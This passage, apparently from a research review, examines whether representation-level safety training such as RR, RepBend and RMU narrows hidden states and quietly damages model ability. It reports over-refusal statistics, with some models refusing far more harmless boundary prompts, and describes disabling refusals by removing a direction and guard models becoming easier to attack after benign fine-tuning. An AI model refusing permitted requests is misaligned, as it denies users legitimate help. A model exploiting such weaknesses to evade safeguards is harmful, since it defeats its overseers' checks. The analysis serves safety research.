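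The sceptic can also argue that safety training should produce a low-dimensional change, because whether to refuse is a yes-or-no question and one dimension is enough to represent the answer. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, describe earlier work by Arditi and colleagues that supports this. Removing a single direction from a model's hidden states reduced its refusals of harmful requests, and adding more of that direction made it refuse harmless ones. Safety training that stretches the hidden states along such a direction would lower their pooled effective rank without erasing anything.

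Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of tasks the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, yet adding any one of them raised refusal rates in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for example whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

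Both findings can be true. If every pair of the 11 directions had a cosine of exactly 0.5, one shared direction would account for 55% of their combined squared length, and the other 45% would be spread evenly over ten more. Training that erased those ten could leave the refusal rate unchanged, even if the model could no longer distinguish between declining a request and asking what the user meant. When Joad and colleagues increased the shared direction, refusals of both harmful and harmless requests rose.

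The simplicity of refusal explains why harmful and harmless requests would move apart along a few directions. It wouldn't explain a drop in variance among harmless requests, such as questions about cooking, law and chemistry, after safety training.

### Layers that don't adapt

The main weakness of the invariance argument is its assumption that the next layer changes to match. In the stretched example, a layer that keeps its old weights of 1 and 1 outputs 11, 9, 31 and 29 instead of 2, 0, 4 and 2. The hidden states still contain the distinction made by the second coordinate, but that coordinate now accounts for 1% of the variance in the output, down from half.

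RR trains adapters only up to layer 20 of Llama-3, so the later layers can't adjust to the changed hidden states. Frozen probes can't adjust either. The anisotropy studies therefore support the sceptic less than they first appear to, because pretraining shapes all of a model's layers together and the later ones learn to work with anisotropic inputs. RepBend and the triplet method penalise changes in the model's output on harmless text, which can lead any trainable later layers to compensate. But the penalty applies only to the training texts, which may not include boundary prompts.

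Further training could adapt the later layers, but the shape of the hidden states affects how long this takes. Suppose a developer fits a linear layer to centred hidden states by gradient descent, using half the mean squared error as the loss. After $t$ steps of size $\eta$, the error along an axis with variance $\lambda$ has been multiplied by

$$(1-\eta\lambda)^t$$

With variances of 1 and 1, as in the original example, a step size of 1 removes the error in one step. With variances of 100 and 1, any step size above 0.02 makes the error along the first axis grow without limit. A step size of 0.01 removes that error in one step, but the error along the second axis then takes 69 steps to halve. Optimisers that adjust the step for each coordinate, such as Adam, reduce this problem when the stretching lines up with the coordinate axes. Still, an invertible map can preserve every distinction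 while making some of them much slower to learn from. A hospital with a few hundred labelled questions and a short training run could notice the slower learning.

### Finite precision

The invariance argument also depends on exact arithmetic, but many language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. The gaps between the numbers it can represent grow with the size of the numbers. Between 64 and 128 it can represent only multiples of 0.5, and between 128 and 256 only whole numbers.

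The map that sends each point $(x,y)$ to $(100x+0.1y,\;100x-0.1y)$ is invertible, since the sum of the new coordinates determines $x$ and their difference determines $y$. It sends (1,1) to (100.1, 99.9) and (1,−1) to (99.9, 100.1). But in bfloat16 both round to (100, 100), so no later layer can distinguish them.

Bfloat16 rounds each coordinate according to its own size, so a large coordinate doesn't make the small ones beside it less precise. The stretched point (10,1), for example, is stored exactly. Detail can be lost when a small value is added to a large one in the same coordinate, as can happen in the residual stream, where each layer adds to the numbers already there. If a coordinate is at 100 and five layers in a row each add 0.2, the exact total is 101, but bfloat16 rounds the first sum, 100.2, back to 100 and does the same with every later one. In a coordinate like the one that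 averages 180 in XLNet, a single addition of less than 0.5 can be lost in the same way.

RR often makes the hidden states of harmful texts much longer, and longer vectors are rounded more coarsely. If the hidden states of boundary prompts also grew longer, rounding could erase some of their detail. But rounding changes a coordinate by at most 0.4% of its value, and the errors partly cancel when a layer sums thousands of coordinates, so rounding is unlikely to explain a large loss of ability unless a few coordinates are huge. Running the same model in 32-bit arithmetic, where numbers near 100 are about 0.000008 apart, would show how much rounding contributes, because any ability lost to rounding should return.

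### When geometry would be informative

These replies show how a change of shape could do harm, but not that it does. To learn more from geometry, researchers would have to connect it to the parts of the model that read the hidden states. For example, they could pass $h$ and $h'$ through the frozen weights of the next layer and compare the results. This would distinguish large shifts that barely affect the output, and so matter little, from small shifts along directions the weights amplify, which may matter a lot.

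Geometric measures would also be more credible if they predicted damage in advance. Across many safety-trained models, a fall in the variance among harmless requests should then predict which models will do worst on related tasks, and do so better than a simpler measure such as the average distance that training moved the hidden states. Class separation predicted the performance of frozen image classifiers but not of fully fine-tuned ones, so the same measure could be useful for predicting how a safety-trained model will perform as it is, but not after further training.

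Researchers could test the invariance argument by fitting a linear map that turns $h'$ back into $h$ on ordinary harmless texts, inserting it just before the frozen layers, and giving the model boundary prompts that were not used in the fitting. If the answers recovered, the sceptic would be right that the information had survived, although the unrepaired model would still give its users worse answers. If a flexible non-linear map fitted on plenty of data also failed to restore the answers, the safety training had probably erased distinctions that the model needed.

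## Whether safety training narrows hidden states, and what follows when it does

A brief search found no measurements of effective rank or anisotropy in models trained with RR, and the results described so far for RMU, RepBend and the triplet loss include none either. Zou and colleagues measured how far harmful hidden states turned and how much longer they became, but these measurements don't determine how much those states vary. The closest evidence comes from pretraining, ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and refusal training.

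RR may not lower effective rank. If harmful and harmless hidden states vary equally along the same 100 directions, the two groups pooled together have an effective rank of 100. Training could meet RR's right-angle condition by moving the variation of the harmful states into 100 new directions, which would double the pooled effective rank to 200. If the harmful states also spread out five times as far, their variance would dominate the pool, and its effective rank would be 118.

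### When rank falls and ability improves

Li and colleagues tracked effective rank through the pretraining of OLMo-2 and Pythia, two families of open models with public copies saved at many points in training. Training loss fell steadily, but effective rank fell, rose and fell again. During the first fall, the models wrote repetitive text that ignored its context. Rank then grew two- to threefold while the models learned the frequencies of short word sequences. During the second fall, their accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, rose sharply.

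Effective rank therefore fell both early in training, when the model's output was useless, and later, when its answers improved. A developer couldn't tell from a drop in effective rank after safety training whether the model had become worse. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational, so the second fall may not have caused the improvement.

They reproduced the three phases in a small linear model that learns to predict tokens. This required some tokens to be much more common than others and the hidden states to have fewer dimensions than there were tokens. The model separated the common tokens first. By the time it had to separate the rare ones, it had no unused dimensions left, so it encoded much of the new information along directions that were already strong. Making all tokens equally common, or providing enough dimensions, removed the second fall in rank. In this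 account, rank falls because the model fits more distinctions into a limited number of dimensions, whereas class collapse removes distinctions.

Li and colleagues got similar results in all six models when they deleted directions. Removing the ten highest-variance directions changed accuracy on the SciQ science questions by at most 1.1 points, and Pythia-1B's accuracy rose from 83.8% to 84.9%. Keeping only those ten cut Pythia-1B's accuracy to 22.5%, and keeping only the top fifty cut it to 31.8%, not far above guessing.

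Supporters of each of the three views can cite this result. If safety training mainly disturbs a few high-variance directions, harmless abilities could survive it, as the designers of these methods expect. If it instead erases many low-variance directions, the model could lose much of its ability while the participation ratio barely changes. A sceptic would reply that variance-based measures are a poor guide to ability if a model can lose its ten highest-variance directions and answer just as well.

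The comparison is uneven, though, because one test removed 10 directions from Pythia-1B's 2,048-dimensional hidden states and the other removed 2,038. Removing ten low-variance directions would have been a fairer comparison, and might also have left accuracy unchanged. The below-chance scores are odd too, because a model that had only lost the information would still get about 25%. The output layer probably gave wrong answers because the altered states were unlike any in its training, so refitting it might have recovered some of the accuracy.

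### Fine-tuning can raise or lower rank

Li and colleagues also measured Tülu 3.1 8B, which AI2 made from Llama-3.1-8B in three stages. AI2 started with supervised fine-tuning on example answers. It then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. Finally, it used reinforcement learning with rewards for answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. Effective rank rose steadily during supervised fine-tuning and DPO, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning.

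Li and colleagues show that DPO's loss has the same form as a contrastive loss with one negative example, so the rise during DPO shows that a contrastive loss doesn't necessarily narrow hidden states. This is relevant to RepBend and the triplet loss, but DPO contrasts the probabilities of two answers to one prompt and has no equivalent of RepBend's clustering term, which gathers different prompts together.

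As rank fell during reinforcement learning, the model lost some problem-solving ability in a way that a normal test would miss. Li and colleagues gave it many tries at each problem in AMC-23, a set of competition maths problems, and counted a problem as solved if any try succeeded. After 2,400 training steps, the model did better than its predecessor with 16 tries per problem but worse with 256. It had become more reliable on problems within its reach but had lost some of the variety that let it occasionally solve others.

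Hidden states that spread over more dimensions don't guarantee broader ability either. Li and colleagues took copies of OLMo-2-1B from successive points in pretraining and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a collection of conversations for training helpful and harmless assistants. Copies with more pretraining had hidden states that spread over more dimensions (a higher effective rank). After fine-tuning, these copies predicted unseen examples from Anthropic-HH better, but showed no such gain on a different collection of instructions.

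### A sequence that ends with safety training

The most direct evidence on how well a model can learn new tasks later comes from Liu and colleagues, who fine-tuned small open models in several successive stages. After each stage, they measured the hidden states on their fixed set of texts. They then gave a copy of the model a small, fixed amount of training on a new task and scored the result. The table shows one sequence for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with effective rank as a share of the model's dimensions.

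| Stage just completed | Effective rank | Anisotropy | Later-task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Safety and refusals | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |
| Short general refresher | 0.64 | 0.14 | 65.2 |

The safety stage came with the lowest rank and the largest single drop in the later-task score, 4.2 points, which seems to fit the hidden-cost view. But this stage was refusal training with a loss computed on text, so the result doesn't test RR or its successors. The stage also came after three others, so the table can't separate the effect of safety data from the effect of coming last.

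Effective rank predicts the later-task score here little better than the number of completed stages does. Across the first five rows, the score correlates at 0.99 with effective rank and at −0.99 with the number of stages. The mathematics and safety stages each lowered effective rank by 0.05, yet the later-task score fell by 2.6 points after mathematics and 4.2 after safety. If safety training does extra harm to later learning, this measure of rank doesn't account for it.

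The refresher is the best evidence that something other than the amount of training matters. It added a sixth round of measurements after more training, and both rank and the later-task score went up, which the number of training stages can't explain. But the refresher used general instruction data, which could have helped with the later task directly. Other properties recovered along with rank, including anisotropy, CKA with the original model and the spread of the next-token probabilities, so any or none of them could be what affects the score.

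Liu and colleagues ran a sequence with safety training first, which could have helped to separate the effects of training order from those of training content. However, they present its results only in charts and give no numbers for the safety stage. They also describe two useful checks, but give no effect sizes for either. The first compares each stage with general instruction training on the same number of tokens, and the second uses a regression to predict later learning from the geometry while allowing for differences between models.

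They do give scores for five models and several kinds of data, and safety has the lowest score in every model. It scores 7.8 to 9.3 points below general data, and the gap is barely smaller in the 7-billion-parameter models than in the 1-billion ones. It isn't clear whether "safety" in this comparison means the earlier training or the later task. If it means the later task, the low scores could show only that refusals are harder to learn. The figures also don't match the sequence above, where Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 69.4 after general training. In this comparison it scores 71.2 for general data.

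The absolute values are also puzzling, because they imply a spectrum that looks surprisingly even for a language model. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1,536 dimensions, so a share of 0.74 is an effective rank of about 1,137, and no single direction could hold more than about 8% of the variance. If the eigenvalues followed a power law, as Li and colleagues found in their models, the exponent would have to be about 0.53 at the start and 0.65 after the safety stage. An exponent of 1 would give a share of only 0.15. The choice of tokens could explain some of the difference, since Li and colleagues used the last token of each text at the last layer, while Liu and colleagues sampled tokens throughout each text.

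The anisotropy values are also uncertain because Liu and colleagues don't state whether they centred the vectors. The values range from 0.08 to 0.19, which is too high for centred vectors of similar length and far below the uncentred values that Ethayarajh found in GPT-2. Qwen may be less anisotropic than GPT-2, which would explain the difference between the two models, but the direction of change in this table is more trustworthy than the values themselves.

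Studies disagree even on whether training narrows or widens hidden states. General instruction training lowered effective rank in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while supervised fine-tuning raised it in Tülu. Liu and colleagues also report that preference training increases anisotropy, while Li and colleagues found that it raises rank. Both preference results could be right, because a shift of the mean can raise anisotropy without lowering rank. The disagreement over supervised training is harder to resolve because both teams measured effective rank. They used different models, texts, layers and training data, and nobody has varied these one at a time. Refusal training narrowed hidden states in this sequence, but it may not do so in general.

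To explain why lower rank should slow later learning, Liu and colleagues use a simple model of a task that depends on a single direction with variance $\sigma_v^2$:

$$\text{examples needed}\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\sigma_v^2}$$

Halving the variance doubles the number of examples needed, which would matter to a hospital with only a few hundred labelled questions about poisons. But the formula assumes that the noise stays constant while the signal shrinks. If training only scaled a direction down, any noise already in the hidden states would shrink with it, and a suitably adjusted classifier would need no extra examples. The model predicts that later learning should suffer most on tasks that depend on the directions that lost the most variance. A general score for later learning, like the one in the table, can't test this.

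### Repeated refusals and a shared direction

Refusal training has a specific reason to push many hidden states the same way, which Labunets derives from the first token of the answer. Let $h$ be the last-layer hidden state that predicts this token, $W$ the matrix whose columns are the output vectors of all tokens, $p$ the predicted probabilities, and $w_r$ the output vector of the target token. The gradient of the loss with respect to $h$ is

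$$g = Wp - w_r$$

Training reduces the loss by moving $h$ against this gradient, towards $w_r$ and away from the vectors of the tokens that the model currently predicts. If every refusal in the training data opens with "I", training pulls the hidden states for all harmful prompts towards the same vector, whether the prompts concern malware or poison.

Labunets measures the concentration with stable rank, which is low when one direction dominates. For the table of target tokens, stable rank equals one divided by the share of refusals that open with the most common token. It is 1 if all refusals open with the same token and 16 if they are split evenly among 16 tokens. If half the refusals open with "I", it is 2, however varied the other half is.

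To test whether this carries over to the hidden states, Labunets fine-tuned copies of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The refusals had between one and sixteen different openings, depending on the copy. Labunets trained each copy until it refused about 60% of the questions, so that the copies were comparable. More varied openings gave the hidden states of the refused questions a higher stable rank, most clearly in the middle and later layers. These refusals were also somewhat harder to disable by interfering with the hidden states.

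This makes the wording of refusals a plausible cause of the concentration in Liu and colleagues' safety stage, where they found strong directions associated with refusal templates. It also suggests an easy remedy, at least for refusal training. RR's loss term for harmful data has no target words, so repeated refusal openings can't cause concentration through that term. They could matter more for RepBend, whose data include harmful requests followed by refusals.

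Labunets reports low stable ranks, about 1 to 3 across 60 harmful prompts, but these don't show that the prompts' hidden states have lost their variety. The same values could occur if harmful and harmless hidden states formed two well-separated groups that were each still varied, because Labunets subtracted the average *harmless* hidden state before calculating them. This subtraction leaves the offset between the two groups in the data. If the squared length of that offset equals the total variance within the harmful group, the stable rank can't exceed 2, even if harmful prompts vary along thousands of directions.

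### Rotation without a change in rank

In the weights, by contrast, training hardly changes the spectrum. Qi and colleagues treat each weight matrix as a set of routes. Each route maps one input direction to one output direction, with a strength given by its singular value. An update can change these strengths, connect inputs to different outputs, or use directions that the matrix previously ignored.

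The singular values barely changed over 29 steps of supervised, preference and reinforcement training. The cosine between the old and new lists of values stayed above 0.9999, even when an update was 29% as large as the original weights. That cosine mostly reflects the largest singular values, so Qi and colleagues also recorded the biggest change to any one value in each matrix. This change averaged 8.6% of the matrix's largest singular value in the most heavily altered model.

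They then undid the changes in strength and kept the rest of each update. In 24 of the 25 cases where training had clearly improved the model, its average score on five maths benchmarks stayed within 4.3 points of the fully trained version's. The exception, a small model trained to imitate the much larger DeepSeek-R1, lost 20.3 points and often fell into long loops of reconsidering its answer. So in most cases the gains came from new connections between inputs and outputs.

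Such connections can change the effective rank of hidden states without changing the singular values of the weights. For example, a matrix might multiply one input direction by 10 and another by 1, with input variances of 1 and 100 along those directions. Both outputs then have a variance of 100, so their effective rank is 2. If training swaps the two multipliers, the singular values are still 10 and 1, but the outputs have variances of 1 and 10,000 and an effective rank of about 1.00. A nearly unchanged spectrum in the weights is therefore not evidence that the spectrum of the hidden states stayed the same.

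Qi and colleagues label none of their 29 training steps as safety training, and almost all their tests of ability are mathematical. A model could do just as well on those tests after losing the ability to distinguish between two kinds of question about poisons.

Liu and colleagues also found that successive LoRA updates increasingly reuse the same directions. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the overlap rose from 0.24 after the first stage to 0.51 after the safety stage. Qi and colleagues found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning produced updates nearly perpendicular to the earlier ones. Both findings can hold because Liu and colleagues compare only the output directions to which the updates write. Two updates can write to the same directions in response to different inputs and still be perpendicular as full matrices. Even then, repeated writing to the same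 output directions could concentrate the variance of hidden states there.

Training can also turn the directions associated with a behaviour without changing how many there are. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, studied two unwanted behaviours: repeating text in a loop, and sycophancy, or agreeing with whatever the user believes. For each behaviour, they selected the neurons that best predicted it and found a small subspace that captured most of the variation in those neurons when the behaviour occurred. They then followed that subspace through further training. To compare two subspaces of dimension $r$, with perpendicular unit vectors as the columns of $U_a$ and $U_b$, they used

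$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert U_a^\top U_b\rVert_F^2$$

which is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. Supervised fine-tuning moved the subspace substantially. Training with rewards mostly kept it in place and changed how often the model entered it, or how strongly it affected the output.

Labunets found a compatible result in the released versions of OLMo-2-1B, where the direction associated with refusal was present after supervised fine-tuning and stayed closely aligned through the later preference and reinforcement stages. Qi and colleagues, however, found no clear difference in weight geometry between supervised and reinforcement updates, except that the supervised updates were generally larger. The contrast that Wang and colleagues describe may therefore depend on how much each kind of training changes the model, as well as on the training objective.

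The supervised result is more relevant to representation-level safety training, because RR and its successors also fit a fixed set of examples and deliberately move hidden states. Such training might rotate the directions behind nearby harmless behaviour without changing its effective rank. The overlap measure could detect this rotation but not narrowing, because it compares subspaces after cutting them to the same number of dimensions.

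### Guard models after harmless fine-tuning

Narrowness could also make safety training easier to lose. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Geometry Collapses*, tested this idea on guard models, which screen the messages sent to other models. They fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset, none chosen to weaken safety. They then compared the hidden states for 40 harmful and 40 harmless prompts, some of which were repeats. Their separation score is the distance between the two groups' averages divided by the sum of each group's average spread.

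| Before → after fine-tuning | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts refused | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Separation score | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |
| Distance between class averages | 12.19 → 0.00 | 12.34 → 9.97 | 11.03 → 7.94 |
| CKA with the original | 1.00 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.83 | 1.00 → 0.83 |

Hossain and colleagues attribute Granite Guardian's collapse to how it keeps its safety features in a few directions, which makes classification efficient but leaves the features exposed when fine-tuning disturbs those directions. As evidence, they report that 77% of the movement in its hidden states lay within a 32-dimensional subspace linked to safety. But they calculated this after the damage and didn't measure concentration beforehand. The figure also differed between WildGuard (65%) and LlamaGuard (51%), although they describe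 both as having more distributed safety features.

A numerical fault in training or measurement may be a simpler explanation for Granite Guardian's zeros. Two class averages are very unlikely to coincide to two decimal places after a short fine-tuning run. But if a fault had turned all of the fine-tuned model's hidden states into zeros, the separation score, the distance and the CKA would all be exactly 0, as would the cosine with the original hidden states, which Hossain and colleagues also report as 0.00. The 77% would then be just the share of the original hidden states that lay in the safety subspace, and would not show where fine-tuning does damage. Until someone repeats the experiment, Granite Guardian, the most dramatic case, is weak support for the link between concentration and fragility.

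The refusal rates are weak evidence too. They come from a keyword search of the answers to 20 prompts, so LlamaGuard's rise from 5% to 15% is a change from one prompt to three. Guard models often answer with a label instead of a refusal, and the search classed 90% of the original LlamaGuard's answers as ambiguous.

The behavioural evidence is better for WildGuard, which is the exception to the geometric account. On four larger collections of harmful prompts, with LlamaGuard as the judge, the share of successful attacks rose from 9.2% to 17.1%, yet the separation score also rose slightly. Hossain and colleagues take the 28% fall in the distance between the class averages as a sign that the boundary had eroded. But the score implies that the spread within the classes fell by about 31%, so the two classes remained as easy to separate as before. Hossain and colleagues conclude that the damage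 lay in how the model used its hidden states to reach a decision, as a sceptic of geometric measures would expect.

They also tried penalizing movement of hidden states within the safety subspace during fine-tuning. With the penalty, WildGuard's attack rate fell to 3.6%, below that of the original model, and its separation score rose to 1.08. The average movement within the subspace hardly changed, at 17.17 with the penalty and 17.21 without it. Neither the distance that hidden states moved nor the separation score would have predicted all three attack rates. The model fine-tuned without the penalty had a higher separation score than the original but was easier to attack, and the model fine-tuned with the penalty had the highest score and was the hardest to attack.

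## Whether standard benchmarks miss the damage

Since geometric measures predict damage poorly, developers mostly rely on ability tests to find it. But these tests can give opposite results for the same model. Simko and colleagues tested the released RR and RepBend versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct alongside their own triplet version. The first four tests below are multiple choice, while the last two require the model to write its own answers.

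| Test | Original | RR | RepBend | Triplet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 63.7 | 63.6 | 60.3 | 63.9 |
| HellaSwag | 57.8 | 57.5 | 60.6 | 59.6 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 81.6 | 81.4 | 81.0 | 81.3 |
| TruthfulQA, supplied answers | 51.7 | 51.6 | 60.1 | 55.4 |
| GSM8K | 75.4 | 75.4 | 49.1 | 74.3 |
| TruthfulQA, written answers | 46.4 | 48.2 | 2.1 | 45.7 |

RepBend raised the model's average on the first four tests by 1.8 points but lowered its average on the last two by 35 points, so a developer who ran only the first four would conclude that it had improved the model. Models trained with RR and the triplet loss scored within two points of the original on both written tests, so not all representation-level safety training causes this kind of damage.

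### Choosing an answer and writing one

TruthfulQA gives the clearest contrast because its supplied-answer and written-answer versions use the same questions. In the supplied-answer version, the score is the share of probability that the model gives to the true answers, and RepBend raised it by 8.4 points. Simko and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reject harmful content also tends to reject falsehoods, which are often harmful. When the RepBend model had to write its own answers, it gave passing answers to only 17 of the 817 questions.

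One reason for the difference is that multiple-choice scoring ignores any probability outside the supplied options. Suppose the original model gives the correct option, B, a probability of 0.70 and each of the other three 0.10. After safety training, it gives 0.90 to a meaningless token, 0.07 to B and 0.01 to each of the others. The model still gets the question right on MMLU because B is more probable than A, C or D. If it had to write its own answer, it would begin with the meaningless token nine times out of ten.

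Multiple-choice tests also never make a model continue from its own mistakes, as it must in a long answer. If a model has a chance $q$ of going irrecoverably wrong at each token, the chance that it gets through $n$ tokens safely is

$$(1-q)^n$$

With 99.9% reliability per token, a one-token answer almost never fails, but a 500-token answer survives only about 61% of the time.

This simple model explains the GSM8K result better than the TruthfulQA one. RepBend's GSM8K score fell to 65% of the original. If answers are about 100 tokens long and breakdowns caused the whole drop, the language model broke down at about 0.43% of tokens. At that rate, 92% of twenty-token answers would avoid a breakdown, so the written TruthfulQA score should have fallen to about 43, but it fell to 2.1. Something about the TruthfulQA questions, or the way the test presented them, must have made the language model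 fail almost at once.

Safety training doesn't necessarily make long answers more likely to fail. *X-Boundary* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied an extended form of RR to a Llama model with eight billion parameters that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length before answering. The model's compliance with harmful requests fell from 55.4% to 13.3%, but it solved half the problems in AIME, a mathematics competition, both before and after the safety training. If each token had carried a 0.43% chance of failure, only about one in 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens would have avoided failure.

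### RepBend in its own paper

Yousefpour and colleagues, who developed RepBend, found almost none of this damage. When they tested it on Llama-3-8B, the GSM8K score fell from 74.5% to 73.0%, and the TruthfulQA score rose from 60.8% to 62.7%. The score on MT-Bench, which tests open-ended answers, fell from 7.84 to 7.71. The largest losses were in coding, from 56.3% to 52.4%, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, from 62.3% to 58.8%.

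Both teams had a stake in the result. Yousefpour and colleagues were promoting RepBend, which they developed, and Simko and colleagues were comparing it with their own method. The two RepBend scores differ by 24 points, which chance can't explain. Yousefpour and colleagues seem to have used only 200 GSM8K questions, since their scores are all multiples of half a point, but even a sample that small has a standard error of about three points.

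Simko and colleagues print wrong answers that are hard to explain as scoring errors. In one GSM8K problem, a garden has 50 ants and half as many bugs, and the task is to find the total number of insects. The RepBend model began to work out half of 50, then started repeating the fragment "illet". Yousefpour and colleagues print the same fragment as RepBend's response to a request about making hydrogen cyanide at home. The breakdown that RepBend produces on harmful requests evidently also occurred during harmless arithmetic. In their own tests on 320 harmful requests, Yousefpour and colleagues saw garbled text only three times with Llama-3.

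The prompt format could explain why only one team saw the failure. Chat models learn from text with special markers around each speaker's turn, but ability tests often leave these markers out. Simko and colleagues don't say whether they included them. Some of the model's answers copy the notation of GSM8K's official solutions, which suggests that the prompts contained worked examples in that notation. RepBend's retain set consisted of chat requests and replies, so it may not have protected the hidden states that such prompts produce. But the original, RR and triplet models didn't fail in this way on the same tests, so the format alone can't explain the failure.

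The length of training may also matter. Yousefpour and colleagues trained Llama-3 for 450 steps and Mistral-7B for 300, using a loss that always rewards moving harmful hidden states further. When Simko and colleagues tested the Mistral version, it was almost unharmed, with GSM8K going from 41.8% to 42.2% and written TruthfulQA from 54.2% to 50.3%. They also trained Llama-3 on a variant of RepBend's loss with a margin, which allows the push on harmful hidden states to stop. After 1,100 steps, this model scored 73.8% on GSM8K and 45.3% on written TruthfulQA. The margin may not fully explain these scores, because they also gave the term that preserves the model's output a weight of 0.9, against 0.3 in RepBend.

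The released Llama-3 version of RepBend therefore probably has a real fault that some prompt formats trigger and others don't. Running it on the same questions with and without the chat markers would test this.

### When written tests miss the damage too

Adding one written test to a set of multiple-choice tests may not be enough to detect the damage. Yousefpour and colleagues also tried RMU and task arithmetic. Task arithmetic trains separate copies of a model on safe and unsafe text and combines their weights, giving the unsafe copy's weights a negative sign. It doesn't compute a loss on hidden states, but its scores show how much two tests' results can conflict.

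| Test | Llama-3-8B | Task arithmetic | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.9 | 66.1 | 58.2 |
| GSM8K | 74.5 | 3.0 | 73.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 62.3 | 66.3 | 45.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 60.8 | 66.5 | 45.8 |
| Writing code | 56.3 | 47.7 | 46.0 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 7.84 | 7.00 | 4.01 |

Task arithmetic reduced the GSM8K score to almost zero, while MMLU rose slightly. The model could probably still reason, since its BIG-Bench Hard score improved, but it may have stopped giving its final answers in a form that the grader could read. RMU, by contrast, barely changed the GSM8K score but halved the MT-Bench score and lowered the BIG-Bench Hard score by 17 points. A developer whose only test of written answers was GSM8K would have missed most of RMU's damage.

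RR did much better than RMU on these tests. The released Llama-3 version scored 55.1% on writing code, 1.2 points below the original, while a version that Yousefpour and colleagues trained themselves scored 51.7%. For Mistral-7B, the released RR model almost certainly scored 35.7%, compared with 37.2% for the original. Their table lists RR's score as 19.6%, but the averages they report come out right only if the coding scores of RR and R2D2, an older defence in the next column, are swapped.

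Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same unmodified model. Simko and colleagues measured 63.7% on MMLU for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Zou and colleagues 65.6%, Yousefpour and colleagues 65.9%, and Lu and colleagues 68.3%. This range is larger than most changes attributed to safety training, so only comparisons within one paper are very informative.

Unlearning can cause narrower damage that barely changes a broad average. If MMLU's 57 subjects counted equally, a model that lost 30 points each in virology and computer security would lose only about one point overall. The trigger words that Dang and colleagues found in models trained with RMU are even harder to detect, because a benchmark that rarely mentions the unlearned topic would seldom include them.

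Benchmarks can also count a side effect as an improvement. *Beyond Forgetting* reported more truthful answers after unlearning, and RepBend improved scores on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Neither change was a target of the training, and in an average, such gains can cancel a loss elsewhere.

### Requests that only sound harmful

Ability tests contain few boundary prompts, so researchers have built separate collections of them. The largest of these, *OR-Bench*, has 80,000 automatically generated prompts. In an informal test, RR reportedly raised Llama-3's refusal rate on a sample of these prompts from 4% to 38.5%.

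Lu and colleagues got a similar result with a version of RR they trained themselves. They wanted to stop multi-turn attacks, in which an attacker approaches a harmful topic through a series of milder questions, so they added conversations of this kind to the harmful set. They compared this version with ordinary refusal training and with their own method, X-Boundary. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B and the larger Qwen2.5-14B. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, and PHTest is another collection of harmless prompts that seem harmful.

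| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | OR-Bench refusals | PHTest refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.3 | 79.1 | 59.2 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| With refusal training | 68.2 | 76.2 | 54.3 | 22.0 | 57.3 |
| With RR | 67.7 | 78.5 | 59.8 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| With X-Boundary | 67.9 | 78.7 | 59.8 | 8.0 | 28.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 80.1 | 82.5 | 79.9 | 1.3 | 4.0 |
| With RR | 79.6 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 32.0 | 64.3 |
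| With X-Boundary | 79.5 | 82.2 | 81.1 | 4.0 | 8.3 |

Qwen2.5-14B is the most extreme case. After RR, it was as good at mathematics as before and slightly better at programming, but it refused nearly two thirds of the PHTest prompts, up from 4%. The three ability scores did not reveal this increase in refusals.

In RR's defense, few people send such prompts. On ordinary user requests from the WildChat collection, Zou and colleagues found that RR added only 20 refusals in 500 for Llama-3 and raised Mistral-7B's refusal rate only from 2.0% to 3.4%. Collections like OR-Bench contain prompts chosen because models are likely to refuse them, so refusal rates on them are a poor guide to how often an average user is refused. But a nurse who asks about overdoses or a programmer who asks about malware will get far more of the extra refusals than someone planning a holiday, and an average over everyone's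 requests hides this.

XSTest is a weak test of the released RR model because Zou and colleagues put it in the retain set. Yousefpour and colleagues may also have scored it in a way that hides refusals. XSTest has 250 safe requests and 200 harmful ones that resemble them, and Yousefpour and colleagues' scores, such as 85.1% for the original Llama-3, correspond to whole numbers out of 450. If 85.1% were a plain compliance rate, Llama-3 would have complied with at least 133 of the 200 harmful requests, which is implausible for a model that refuses most of them elsewhere. They probably counted refusals of harmful requests as correct. If so, a model could refuse more requests of both kinds and keep the same score. Lu and colleagues, whose figures fit the 250 safe requests alone, found that refusals rose from 6.8% to 23.6% with their version of RR. They had also changed the harmful set, so this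 doesn't isolate the effect of having XSTest in the retain set.

Safety training that doesn't target hidden states can also cause over-refusal. In experiments by Lu and colleagues, refusal training raised Llama-3's average refusal rate on four collections of boundary prompts from 9% to 37%, while RR raised it to 35%. In experiments by Yousefpour and colleagues, DPO cut Llama-3's compliance with harmless WildJailbreak requests from 92.0% to 28.4%, but its MMLU score fell by only 0.6 points.

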